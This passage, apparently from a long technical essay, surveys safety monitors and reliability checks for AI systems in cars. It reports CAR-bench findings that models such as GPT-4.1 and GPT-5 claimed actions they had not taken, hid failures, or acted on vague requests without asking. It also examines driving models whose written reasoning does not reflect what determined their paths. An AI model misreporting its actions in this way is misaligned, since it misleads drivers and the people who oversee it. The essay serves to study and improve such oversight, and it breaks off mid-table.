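The monitor should not return control as soon as the score turns positive, or the car may lurch as control switches back and forth. A common remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for switching to the fallback. The fallback also needs its own sensor data. If it shares the monitor's lidar and the lidar fails in fog, the monitor may never switch, and the fallback will not detect obstacles to brake for. Stopping in a motorway lane or on a level crossing creates a new danger, so the fallback may need to reach the hard shoulder or clear the crossing first.

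For voice commands, the fallback is usually to do nothing. Lynk & Co's new headlight rule is a small monitor of this kind. Such a rule should block voice commands to turn the headlights off while the car is moving, but never commands to turn them on, because the driver who crashed reportedly could not turn them back on.

### SENTIL on a simulated and a real drive

Quansah and Bonnah tested this kind of intervention in a 15-minute simulated city drive. At a crowded junction, the car was within its lane-position limits, so a monitor that checked only lane position would have detected no problem. But uncertainty about where pedestrians would walk reduced the estimated chance of avoiding a collision to 94%, below the required 99%. This violation caused the car to slow down and leave more room at the side, and the estimate rose back above 99% within 1.8 seconds.

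SENTIL then ran in a real autonomous vehicle on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55. It checked 60 rules 85 times a second during a two-hour, 87-kilometre drive, for a total of 612,000 cycles. Each cycle had to finish within 11.76 milliseconds, before the next set of readings arrived, and the slowest took 11.09 milliseconds. SENTIL found 23 violations, including three in which the estimated chance of avoiding a collision fell below the required minimum as the car merged into dense traffic.

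The drive shows that a cheap computer can check dozens of detailed rules fast enough, but it provides much less evidence about safety. Quansah and Bonnah don't report how many of the 23 violations were real hazards, or whether the monitor missed any. This matters if the monitor is to control the car, because 23 violations in two hours is about one every five minutes. If each one had made the car brake to a halt, the monitor would itself have been a hazard. Gentler responses, like the one in the simulation, suit rules that a car breaks so often.

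The computer's average cycle also used 81% of the available time, so a carmaker with 100 rules of similar complexity would need faster hardware or less frequent checks.

### Rules about things that no sensor measures

All of these rules use numbers the car already has, such as gaps and speeds. A rule like "Stop if a police officer is directing traffic" is harder to check because no sensor outputs a number for police officers. Engineers could train a detector for each such rule, but *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the numbers inside an existing image network instead.

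An image network turns each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and similar scenes usually get similar lists. The engineer supplies a few reference pictures of the situation. The monitor measures how far the current picture's embedding is from the nearest reference, and treats the situation as present if the distance is below a threshold. In one example, the rule was that a robot gripper must not be holding an object, and the threshold was 0.409. In four successive pictures, the distances from the references for an empty gripper were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting each distance from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and, when the gripper closes on the object, about −0.02. The score for "always" is again the smallest margin, here about −0.02.

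Everything depends on the threshold. Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to set it so that the monitor misses few real cases. They collect n example runs and record, for each, the largest distance at which the situation was truly present. They sort these distances and take the one in position

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

where α is the acceptable rate of failure. With 99 runs and an α of 10%, this is the 90th smallest distance. In a new run, the threshold will then cover every true case with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the new run comes from the same conditions as the examples. In a simple simulated driving task, this raised the share of true cases that the monitor found from 83% to 93%, while the share of its reports that were correct fell from 87% to 79%.

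On recordings of real robot arms, the method's F1 score, which combines the two shares just mentioned, averaged 0.81 out of 1. Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model given the same pictures and a question, scored 0.39. The comparison covered only five episodes, and Qwen2-VL-2B is an old, small model.

None of the tests involved a road vehicle, and a 7% miss rate would be far too high for a rule about pedestrians. The guarantee also fails when conditions change, so a threshold set in sunshine is not guaranteed to work in fog. Because the monitor relies on another neural network that uses the same camera, it may well make errors in the same cases as the model it checks. The monitor is better suited to adding a warning than to replacing a lidar check.

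### Who checks a rule that a model wrote?

Writing rules in formal logic is slow, but language models can help. Ballardini and Sotelo used them to translate spoken-style directions into a logic language called answer set programming. A program in this language describes what a valid plan must look like, and a solver finds every plan that fits. They wrote the traffic rules by hand and used the language models only to add the constraints for each trip, such as "turn left at the next junction, then go straight, then turn right".

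For that instruction, the traffic rules alone allowed 463 plans. ChatGPT-4o added constraints requiring exactly one left turn, one straight crossing and one right turn, in that order. This cut the number of plans to eight, the correct number, presumably because each of the three junctions could be a crossroads or a roundabout. The plan therefore still works if a roundabout has replaced a crossroads since the last map update. The solver took 0.023 seconds.

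The researchers tried seven models on three such instructions. Some outputs contained syntax errors, and one set of constraints was contradictory, so no plan could satisfy it. When the researchers left the handbook of traffic rules out of the prompt, a model mixed dialects of the language and wrote contradictory rules. They tested only the logic, without a simulated or real car.

A solver detects errors of these kinds immediately. A rule that is valid and consistent but wrong is more dangerous. Suppose a model translates "always keep at least 8 m" as "eventually keep at least 8 m". A path with gaps of 12, 9 and 7 metres scores −1 under the correct rule and 4 under the wrong one, so a monitor using the wrong rule would run without error and approve the path.

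Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that a language model may propose such rules or predict what will happen next, but people have to vet the rules, and the software that enforces them must remain formal. If a model's prediction proves unreliable, the monitor should discard it and go back to checking what has actually happened. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, but human review is hard to avoid, because a second language model translating the rule back into English for comparison may well misread the same phrase in the same way.

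An engineer can find many of the errors without reading the logic, by writing short recordings with known verdicts before the model produces the rule. For example, gaps of 12, 9 and 7 m must fail, and gaps of 12, 9 and 8.5 m must pass. The first example exposes the "eventually" mistake. The set should also include recordings in which the rule's condition occurs, because every recording from an ordinary road satisfies "if the speed is above 300 km/h, keep at least 8 m", whatever the gap.

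This kind of review is practical for permanent safety rules, which rarely change, but impossible for instructions that a driver gives on the road. Ballardini and Sotelo's division of the work offers a solution, because in answer set programming a constraint can only remove plans. If the model misunderstands the driver, the car may turn left instead of right or find no plan, but any remaining plan still obeys the traffic rules that people wrote and checked.

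That protection holds only if the model writes nothing but constraints. In a fourth experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4.5 to handle a detour by writing new rules as well as constraints, and the 47 it produced modelled the detour correctly. But added rules can create new plans, including illegal ones. During a drive, a car should accept only constraints from the model. A program can enforce this by rejecting every other type of line.

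## Getting a model to recognise and state its limits

Checks against maps, sensors and rules catch a bad output after the model produces it. An assistant could avoid some of these errors by stating that it has no map or cannot determine which trailhead the driver means. In the 2024 study of routes from a Virginia campus, none of the three models did so. Chen and colleagues note that the models' interfaces carried a standing disclaimer, such as "Gemini may display inaccurate info", but that an inattentive user can easily ignore it. They propose warnings in context, where a model tells the user before starting a task if it lacks the necessary information, and indicates when it is less certain of a result. The model should also decline the task if necessary.

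The car's software can handle some limits without the model. It has a record of which tools are connected, so ordinary code can trigger the sentence "I have no map connection, so I can't give directions". The problem is harder when a tool works but lacks one setting, or returns an incomplete result. It is harder still when the request has two possible meanings, because then no software reports an error.

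### CAR-bench: missing tools and vague requests

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests models on all of these situations in a simulated car. Kirmayr and Stappen work at BMW, and André at Augsburg University. Of the assistant's 58 tools, 29 look something up, such as the weather or the window positions, 27 change something, such as the destination or the fan speed, and two have no effect on the car. The assistant must also follow 19 policies, one of which is to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Code checks 12 of the policies and a language model judges the other seven. Another language model plays the driver and communicates by text.

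The 100 base tasks are requests that the assistant can complete. In the 90 hallucination tasks, the researchers removed something the assistant needs, so the correct response is to admit the limit:

| What is missing | Example | What the assistant should admit |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The command for the sunshade, which has to be open before the sunroof | It cannot open the sunroof |
| A tool's parameter | The destination field in the route search | It cannot search for routes to Paris |
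| Part of a tool's result | The position of one rear window, returned as "unknown" | It cannot tell whether that window needs closing |

The 50 disambiguation tasks contain vague requests, such as "open the sunroof" without a percentage. The assistant has to resolve the ambiguity using the policies, the driver's words, stored preferences, default rules and the state of the car, in that order. It may ask the driver only if more than one valid option remains. If the driver's stored preference is 50%, the assistant fails if it opens the sunroof fully or asks how far to open it.

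Base and disambiguation tasks also fail if the assistant makes a wrong change and then corrects it, because an unexpected movement in the car could distract the driver.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Kirmayr and colleagues ran each task three times and reported two measures:

Pass@3 = share of tasks with at least one success in three trials

Pass^3 = share of tasks with three successes in three trials

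GPT-5 solved 68% of the disambiguation tasks in at least one of three attempts (Pass@3), but only 36% in all three (Pass^3). Of the 50 tasks, it therefore solved 18 every time, 16 some of the time and 16 never. Pass^3 is the more useful measure for a car because the owner will make the same request many times and expect the same result.

The table gives Pass^3 in per cent, with Pass@3 in brackets. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the leaderboard that Kirmayr and colleagues keep on the project's website.

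| Model | Base | Hallucination | Disambiguation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 (93) | 48 (71) | 46 (68) |
| GPT-5 | 66 (88) | 60 (82) | 36 (68) |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 (85) | 57 (81) | 42 (70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 (86) | 52 (74) | 38 (66) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63 (83) | 46 (71) | 32 (62) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 59 (80) | 41 (75) | 22 (52) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 48 (62) | 32 (52) | 22 (34) |
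| GPT-4.1 | 57 (69) | 31 (45) | 22 (46) |
| Qwen3-32B | 45 (77) | 27 (62) | 22 (50) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 (42) | 37 (60) | 12 (28) |

None of these models got above 60% on the hallucination tasks or reached 50% on disambiguation. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before it answered raised its Pass^3 score by nine points on the hallucination tasks but did not change its score on disambiguation.

The website's claim that the best model "still hallucinates 40% of the time" is a misreading of the 60% score. GPT-5 failed at least once on 40% of the tasks, but in single attempts it succeeded 74% of the time. The researchers also reviewed GPT-5's failures over five trials and found that errors by the simulated driver were the only cause in eight hallucination tasks and four disambiguation tasks.

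### Completing the request or obeying the policy

Kirmayr and colleagues conclude that models prioritise completing requests over following policy. Acting too early caused about 80% of GPT-5's persistent failures on base tasks and about 90% of its failures on disambiguation tasks. In one case, the simulated driver said "Turn on the fan". GPT-5 searched for a stored preference, found none, and set the fan to level 1 when it should have asked.

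On the hallucination tasks, GPT-4.1 often reported actions it had not performed, which accounted for about 40% of the failures the researchers analysed. When the sunshade command was missing, it opened the sunroof anyway and said the sunshade was fully open. GPT-5 more often did not mention the problem (about 70%). When it could not read the position of a rear window, it closed the driver's window, reported that the air conditioning was on, and said nothing about the rear window. A driver is less likely to notice this kind of error, because everything the assistant said was true.

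The researchers blame training that rewards plausible, complete answers, since human raters often miss omissions. GPT-5 also followed the same policy in some trials and broke it in others, so it could follow the policy, but not reliably.

Developers can train a model to decline questions outside its scope. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) describes a driving model whose developers added such questions to its training data, including one about the best tourist spots in London, so that it would learn to refuse them. This teaches a model which subjects to avoid, but it would not help when a permitted request fails because a window sensor returned nothing.

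Admitting a limit is not always enough, as an example in *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. A simulated driver asks for the front defroster because the windows are fogging up. The policy requires the fan to be at level 2 or higher when the defroster is on, but the fan is off and the model cannot control it. GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster and the air conditioning and reported that both were working. With extra instructions from the researchers, it explained that it could not activate the defroster without the fan. CAR-bench counts this as a success, yet the driver, who had just said "I can't see very well", still has a fogged windscreen. A better reply would also tell the driver to turn up the fan by hand, or to pull over if that doesn't work.

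### Later models, and code that enforces the limit

Newer models have passed 60% on hallucination tasks. On a slightly larger, 254-task version of the test, Wu and colleagues measured a Pass^3 of 73.5% for GPT-5.5, and their averages imply about 64% for GLM-5.2. Disambiguation has improved much less. GPT-5.5 scored 39.3% and GLM-5.2 48.2%, close to the 46% that Claude Opus 4.6 reached.

Wu and colleagues then had a language model compare successful and failed attempts and write short instruction files from them, for example on operating the exterior lights. The assistant loads the relevant files at each turn. GPT-5.5's overall Pass^3 rose from 59.9% to 94.5%, but this was measured on the same tasks that the instructions came from. In a fairer test, on 30 hidden tasks from a 2026 competition based on CAR-bench, the method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50% to 70%.

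Another entrant, *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026), has the model write a short program for each request and enforces the policies in the functions that the program calls. If a tool returns "unknown", the software replaces the word with a marker that halts the program if the program tries to use the value, and the assistant must then report the missing information. The program can also check whether a tool exists before calling it. With this software, GPT-OSS-120B's Pass^3 on the hidden tasks rose from 13.3% to 60%, the same score that GPT-5.5 achieved with it.

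The runner-up in the same part of the competition matched Matveev's entry with 57 successes in 90 trials, but its Pass^3 was only 50%. Its successes were spread over more tasks, so it completed fewer tasks in all three trials. Fixed code makes an assistant more consistent because it applies each policy in every trial without relying on the model to do so.

Code is less useful for deciding when the assistant should ask a question. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Claude Opus 4.8 with 25 fixed checks solved all ten hidden hallucination tasks at least once and seven every time, but only four of the ten hidden disambiguation tasks every time. The developers explain that code can check whether the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. With only ten tasks of each kind, a single task changes a score by ten points, so the size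 of the difference is uncertain. The checks also made the assistant slow, at 19.2 seconds per turn compared with 3.2 for the organisers' baseline.

### Calibration

To decide when to ask, software needs a measure of how likely the model is to be wrong. One candidate is the probability the model gives to each option. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the destinations it chooses with 80% confidence should be correct.

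Engineers can test this by sorting recorded answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, is the expected calibration error:

error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 100 choices with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. It is overconfident by 15 points in the first group and 5 points in the second, so its calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 points. If the overconfidence is consistent, a simple formula fitted to recorded cases can lower the model's confidence to match its accuracy.

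Calibration alone doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are likely to be wrong. Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Glare on the camera images made Qwen3.5-9B much less accurate, but its confidence didn't fall to match.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

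Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a short list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It achieves that rate even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, but the lists are then longer. Kapoor and colleagues used the same calculation to set the threshold for their image monitor.

Suppose engineers have 99 recorded requests for which they know the place the driver meant, and they accept a 10% error rate.

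1. For each request, they take the probability that the model gave to the correct place and subtract it from 1. If the model gave the correct place 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
2. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They take the score in position (1 − 0.10) × (99 + 1) = 90. This 90th smallest score is the threshold. Say that it is 0.80.
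4. For each new request, the software keeps every candidate with a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

The number of candidates left determines what the assistant does:

| Model's probabilities | Candidates left | Assistant's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 0.18, 0.10 | 1 | Starts navigation |
| 0.48, 0.41, 0.11 | 2 | Asks which of the two the driver means |
| Six places, all about 0.17 | 0 | Asks for more detail |

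The list is guaranteed to contain the correct place at least 90% of the time if the new request comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. The new request's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of ranking from 1st to 90th and not exceeding the threshold.

That 90% is an average over all requests. If nine requests in ten are for places in cities and the list is right for 95% of them, it could be right for only 45% of rural requests and still meet the target. The figure is also an average over possible sets of recordings. With a single set of 99 recordings, the true rate will usually be within about six points of 90%.

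A change in driving conditions voids the guarantee because the new request's score is then no longer equally likely to have any rank. Suppose the 99 recordings come from commuters near Munich, and the owner takes the car on holiday to rural Portugal. The model has learned less about places there, so it gives the correct ones lower probabilities. If 30% of them now score above 0.80, the list will omit the right place 30% of the time, and engineers can't detect this from the calculation. Updating the model also voids the guarantee, so engineers have to collect new scores after each update. They can also monitor how often drivers correct the destination, since a rise suggests that the old threshold no longer fits.

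KnowNo, a robot planner that researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses this method to decide when to ask for help. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists possible actions as a multiple-choice question, with an extra choice for "none of these", and gives each a probability. The software removes the choices whose probability is below the threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose. The promised success rate depends on the person choosing correctly.

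The earlier robot planner SayCan, which Chakraborty and colleagues also describe, handles a different limit. It multiplies the language model's probability for each action by the estimated chance that the robot can perform it, then chooses the action with the highest product. If the model gives 0.6 to an action that succeeds 10% of the time and 0.3 to one that succeeds 80% of the time, the products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the robot takes the second action. This helps the robot avoid actions beyond its ability, but SayCan always chooses an action and never asks for help, even when two products are almost equal.

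### Highlighting doubtful words

A warning is useful only if it changes what people do. *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2024) tested whether warnings do this, using a system called HEAR. People moved through simulated homes on a computer, following directions written by a language model, such as "Walk past the couch and turn right". In a sample of 40 directions, two-thirds contained at least one error. HEAR compares each phrase with images of the intended route and highlights up to three phrases that look wrong. Clicking on a highlight opens a menu of three possible corrections.

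The study also roughly tests Chen and colleagues' proposal, because the comparison group received a standing disclaimer that the directions might be imperfect. Highlights raised the share of people who reached the destination by 6.7 percentage points over the disclaimer alone, and suggested corrections added another 2.2 points. The abstract reports the total as a 13% increase, which must be relative and implies a rise from about 68% to 77%. The average final distance from the destination fell by 29%.

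HEAR's detector was mediocre, scoring 66.5 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, against 43.8 for random guessing. When Zhao and colleagues marked the errors and supplied the corrections by hand, success rose by a further ten points, so better detection would probably help.

This evidence only weakly supports warnings in context. The study recruited 80 people, and each version of the system had 90 walks, so the 8.9-point gain amounts to eight more successes, which could partly be due to chance. Users could also press a button to check whether they had arrived, and those shown highlights and suggestions pressed it more often. Zhao and colleagues think the hints encouraged people to keep trying, which is harder for a driver who has taken the wrong motorway exit.

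### Overtrust

Chen and colleagues warn that a model which gives directions without stating its limits encourages overtrust, meaning people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. They did not measure this in drivers. HEAR provides some indirect evidence, though from people at a computer.

People can overtrust a warning as well as an answer. In one case, HEAR highlighted a correct instruction to leave by the door on the right and suggested deleting it. A user who saw only the highlight still reached the destination, but another who also saw the suggestion went the wrong way. Zhao and colleagues think the mistaken highlight and suggestion reinforced each other.

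Confidence ratings also suggest that users could not tell good warnings from mediocre ones. On a five-point scale, users with HEAR's highlights and suggestions rated their confidence in their path at 4.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those with only the disclaimer. Users with the hand-made corrections averaged 4.1, although their success rate was ten percentage points higher than that of HEAR's users.

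This is a reason for a car to name the specific problem, as in "I found two trailheads called Miller Gap", which the driver can check. Zhao and colleagues chose not to show percentages because percentages may be miscalibrated and people interpret them differently. Highlighted text is also a poor choice for a driver, so the car would have to speak the warning.

### How often to ask the driver

An assistant could avoid many errors by asking about everything, but each question takes some of the driver's attention. A driver who hears too many questions will also start to say "yes" without listening, so confirmations will no longer catch errors.

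A stricter error target makes the assistant ask more questions. If the engineers in the destination example lowered the target from 10% to 1%, they would have to use the highest of their 99 scores as the threshold. If that score were 0.97, every place with a probability of at least 0.03 would stay on the list. All three candidates would then remain for the request that the assistant previously answered without a question, so it would have to ask.

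A simple rule is to ask when

chance of being wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

Suppose a question takes the driver five seconds to answer. Driving to the wrong trailhead wastes 50 minutes, or 3,000 seconds, so the assistant should ask if the chance of a mistake is above about 0.2%. A wrong fan speed takes perhaps five seconds to correct, so asking about it is never worthwhile. CAR-bench doesn't account for this difference. It requires the assistant to ask about the fan if the driver has no stored preference, though most drivers would probably rather get level 1 and say "higher". The failures to ask that it counts therefore include some that would hardly matter in a real car.

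Five seconds of a driver's attention matter more at a busy junction than in a car park, so the timing of a question is important as well as its length. The assistant should settle the destination before the car sets off and hold minor questions until the car is stationary. For actions that could injure someone, such as unlocking the doors at speed, the system should follow a fixed rule rather than rely on an estimated probability.

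Looking up the answer silently can also be too slow. In CAR-bench's tests, GPT-5 averaged 22.7 seconds per model call, and one request can need several calls. If the assistant has narrowed the choice to two places, asking the driver is usually quicker.

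## Making a model's reasoning open to inspection

Well-timed questions and warnings will prevent some mistakes. When one still happens, an investigator has to find out which part of the system caused it. No one can read a model's billions of numerical weights line by line, as engineers read ordinary program code. Several driving models now write a reason before they plan a path, but the reason helps an investigator only if it influenced the path.

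### Three records of one wrong turn

Suppose the navigation software instructs a driving model to turn right at a junction, and the car turns left into a side street. An investigator might have these records:

| Record | What the investigator finds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Log of inputs, tool calls and results | The model received "turn right", the images show cones on the pavement, and the planned path bends left | Why the model planned that path |
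| Reasoning the model wrote | "Turn left because cones block the road on the right" | Whether the cones affected the path at all |
| Measurements of internal activity | While computing the path, the model drew mainly on the car's recent movement, a slight drift to the left | Whether a different movement would have led to a different path |

Ordinary software writes the log, so the log's accuracy doesn't depend on the model. If the model had received "turn left", the investigator would examine the routing engine instead. For a voice assistant, the log is often enough. If the driver asked to avoid toll roads and the tool call omits that setting, the log shows where the error occurred.

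The written reasoning suggests a cause, but it is also output from the model under investigation. The images show that the sentence is wrong about the cones, but not whether the false belief caused the left turn or the model produced the sentence to fit a turn it was going to make anyway.

Internal measurements include attention weights, which show how strongly each step of the calculation draws on each earlier token. Researchers can also read the model's internal numbers and then change them, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model. If changing a number alters the output, that is better evidence that the number affects the output than reading it alone.

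A log that includes the original inputs, the model version and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) also lets engineers recover the other records. Because the weights stay the same between updates, they can rerun the calculation and measure the model's internal activity. They can then test whether the cones caused the left turn by erasing them from the images and rerunning the model to see if its output is still a left turn.

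### How a driving model writes a reason before a path

A reasoning vision-language-action model first writes text such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then produces a path. In probabilities:

P(reasoning and path | scene) = P(reasoning | scene) × P(path | scene, reasoning)

Here "scene" means the camera images, the car's recent movement and any navigation instruction. The model generates the path after the reasoning, so the path can depend on the reasoning. But the model still has access to the scene at that point, and the formula allows it to compute the path from the scene alone.

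Models connect reasoning to planning in different ways. AutoVLA writes one sequence, with its reasoning followed by tokens that stand for movements. ORION passes internal numbers from a special planning token to a separate planner, which doesn't receive the written reasoning. In OmniDrive, the part that plans the path doesn't use the reasoning.

NVIDIA, the chip company, uses two networks in its Alpamayo models. A vision-language model writes one sentence, and a smaller network called the action expert produces the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the connection: each layer of the action expert can draw on the numbers that the matching layer of the larger model stored for the images, the recent movement, the prompt and the reasoning. The action expert starts from random noise and corrects it in small steps:

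new path = old path + step size × correction(old path, scene, reasoning)

With a step size of 0.2, this takes five steps and produces 64 pairs of numbers. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for one tenth of a second.

### The data behind Alpamayo's explanations

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises the explanations in earlier driving datasets. Some were vague, for example advising caution, and some cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Others explained a decision by events that happened after it, because the human or model annotators had watched the whole video.

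NVIDIA built a set of 700,000 video segments with explanations from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. For most types of event, the key moment is about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. Human annotators first watched the two seconds before that moment and marked anything that might matter, such as a stopped lorry. They watched the next six seconds only after marking these, then chose the driver's decision from a fixed list of seven options for speed and eight for steering. Finally, they wrote a sentence linking the decision to causes they had already marked.

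People labelled or checked roughly 10% of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. GPT-5 also graded the explanations, and its grades matched human ones 92% of the time. In GPT-5's grading, explanations from the structured method scored 133% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

The procedure prevents explanations that rely on later events, but the annotators had to infer the driver's reasons from video. They might write that a driver slowed for a pedestrian when the real reason was a noise in the engine. The model therefore learns to write explanations that a careful observer would find convincing, which may not give the actual causes.

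### Rewarding agreement between words and driving

After this training by imitation, the model's sentences sometimes contradicted its paths. In one case it wrote that the car should stop and then move off, but planned a path that stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Three rewards made up the score:

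- **Reasoning quality.** Another model compares the sentence with the reference explanation and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Agreement.** Software converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the sentence. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the software can't interpret the sentence.
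- **Path quality.** The score falls if the path is far from the human driver's, hits something or moves jerkily.

If the model writes "Stop to yield to the pedestrian", it earns the agreement reward when its planned path brakes in a straight line and nothing when the path continues at a steady speed. The table shows the results for a small version with 0.5 billion parameters. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

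| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows that judging a model by its explanations can be misleading. Rewarding good reasoning alone raised the reasoning grade by almost half, but the model's sentences matched its driving less often than before. The agreement reward corrected this.

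Reasoning that agrees with the output can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what determined the output. A model can earn the reward by planning a path from the scene and writing a sentence that describes it. The software also checks only the behaviour, so a model that brakes for a red light but writes "stop to yield to the pedestrian" gets the full score for agreement.

### Does writing a reason improve the driving?

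NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on the same video segments to output only paths. In one test, each model proposed six paths and was scored on the one closest to the human driver's. On difficult scenes, the average error over about six seconds was 0.868 metres with reasoning and 0.994 without. On more ordinary scenes, the errors were closer, at 0.794 metres with reasoning and 0.834 without.

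The simulated drives are less convincing. Across 75 difficult scenarios, the car left the road in 11% with reasoning and 17% without. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which the abstract reports as a 25% reduction. The difference is about one scenario, and the margins of error are two and three percentage points. The average distance between at-fault incidents barely changed, at 0.87 kilometres compared with 0.86. A test car also drove through city streets without human intervention, but NVIDIA gives no distance for these trips.

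Reasoning probably did help on the difficult scenes. The sentence may guide the path while the car is driving, or training the network to write such sentences may have taught it to use the relevant parts of the scene. The sentence would explain the car's actions only if it guides the path; otherwise, the car could drive just as well without it. To tell which is true, researchers have to change the sentence and measure what happens to the path.

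### Deleting, altering and swapping the reasoning

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) let four driving models write their reasoning, edited the text, and had each model plan a path from the edited version. They kept the images and everything else the same.

| Edit | What replaces the original text |
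|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | Full stops and line breaks of the same length |
| Swap | The decision from another scene, such as "accelerate" in place of "slow down" |
| Rewrite | A different decision, such as "nudge right" in place of "nudge left" |
| Negate | A stock sentence denying the decision, such as one stating that there is no need to stop |
| Paraphrase | The same meaning in other words |

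The paraphrase is a control, because a model may react to any change of wording. The researchers measured the average distance between the old and new paths and subtracted the paraphrase's effect:

effect of an edit = change after the edit − change after the paraphrase

If negating the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3, the change of meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the camera images. The figures below are in metres, and those for the text edits exclude the paraphrase's effect.

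| Model | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some normal text than on what the text meant. Replacing ORION's decision with a different one had no more effect than rewording the original decision. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on a second dataset.

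Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, and all three changes of decision moved its path by about half a metre or more, although the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design as Alpamayo-R1, but the version of R1 in this test was trained only by imitation, while 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. The result fits NVIDIA's claim that reinforcement learning ties the words to the driving, but the comparison can't show which reward was responsible.

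Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning sentence changed its planned path barely more than paraphrasing the sentence did. A wrong sentence could pull the model off course, but it could apparently plan much the same path without one, which supports the idea that much of the benefit of reasoning comes during training.

It may also be safer if false reasoning has little effect on the planned path. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and someone inserts "the path ahead is clear" into the model's reasoning, the car should still brake based on its camera images. But the reasoning is then a poor explanation of the path, because true sentences may have little effect too. Giving the reasoning more control over the planner therefore means giving up some resistance to bad reasoning.

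### When the words and the path disagree

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited paths went in the direction given in their reasoning. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

These results can be consistent with the editing test, in which the meaning of AutoVLA's text had little effect on its path. The text and path can agree because both depend on the same images and instructions, so agreement in normal driving is weak evidence that the text affects the path.

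The test may be too strict for Alpamayo. Many of its steering decisions are "nudges", which NVIDIA defines as brief shifts to pass an obstacle. A car that moves left around a parked van and returns to its lane could end up to the left or right of where it started, especially if the road bends. Checking the whole path, as NVIDIA's agreement reward does, would be fairer. Even so, an investigator should not assume that "nudge left" in the record means the car went left.

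The researchers then used image-editing software to erase the object that each model had named as its reason, in more than 400 cases across three models. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object. This is a better result than in DriveBench, where many answers barely depended on the image. The paths also changed, but sometimes didn't match the new reasoning. Manalu and colleagues give examples but don't report how often this occurred.

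### A model that drove as well without images

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that a driving model's reasoning is a by-product of its training and does not determine its plan. They built a dataset of about 50,000 recorded driving moments and had GPT-4.1 write explanations for them, given the facts of the scene and the path the human driver took. They then trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with different information removed.

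The table shows scores for three-second plans, and higher scores are better. The first score compares the plan with the human driver's path. The second comes from a simulation in which the model controls the car and the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| Version | Match with human driver | Simulated driving |
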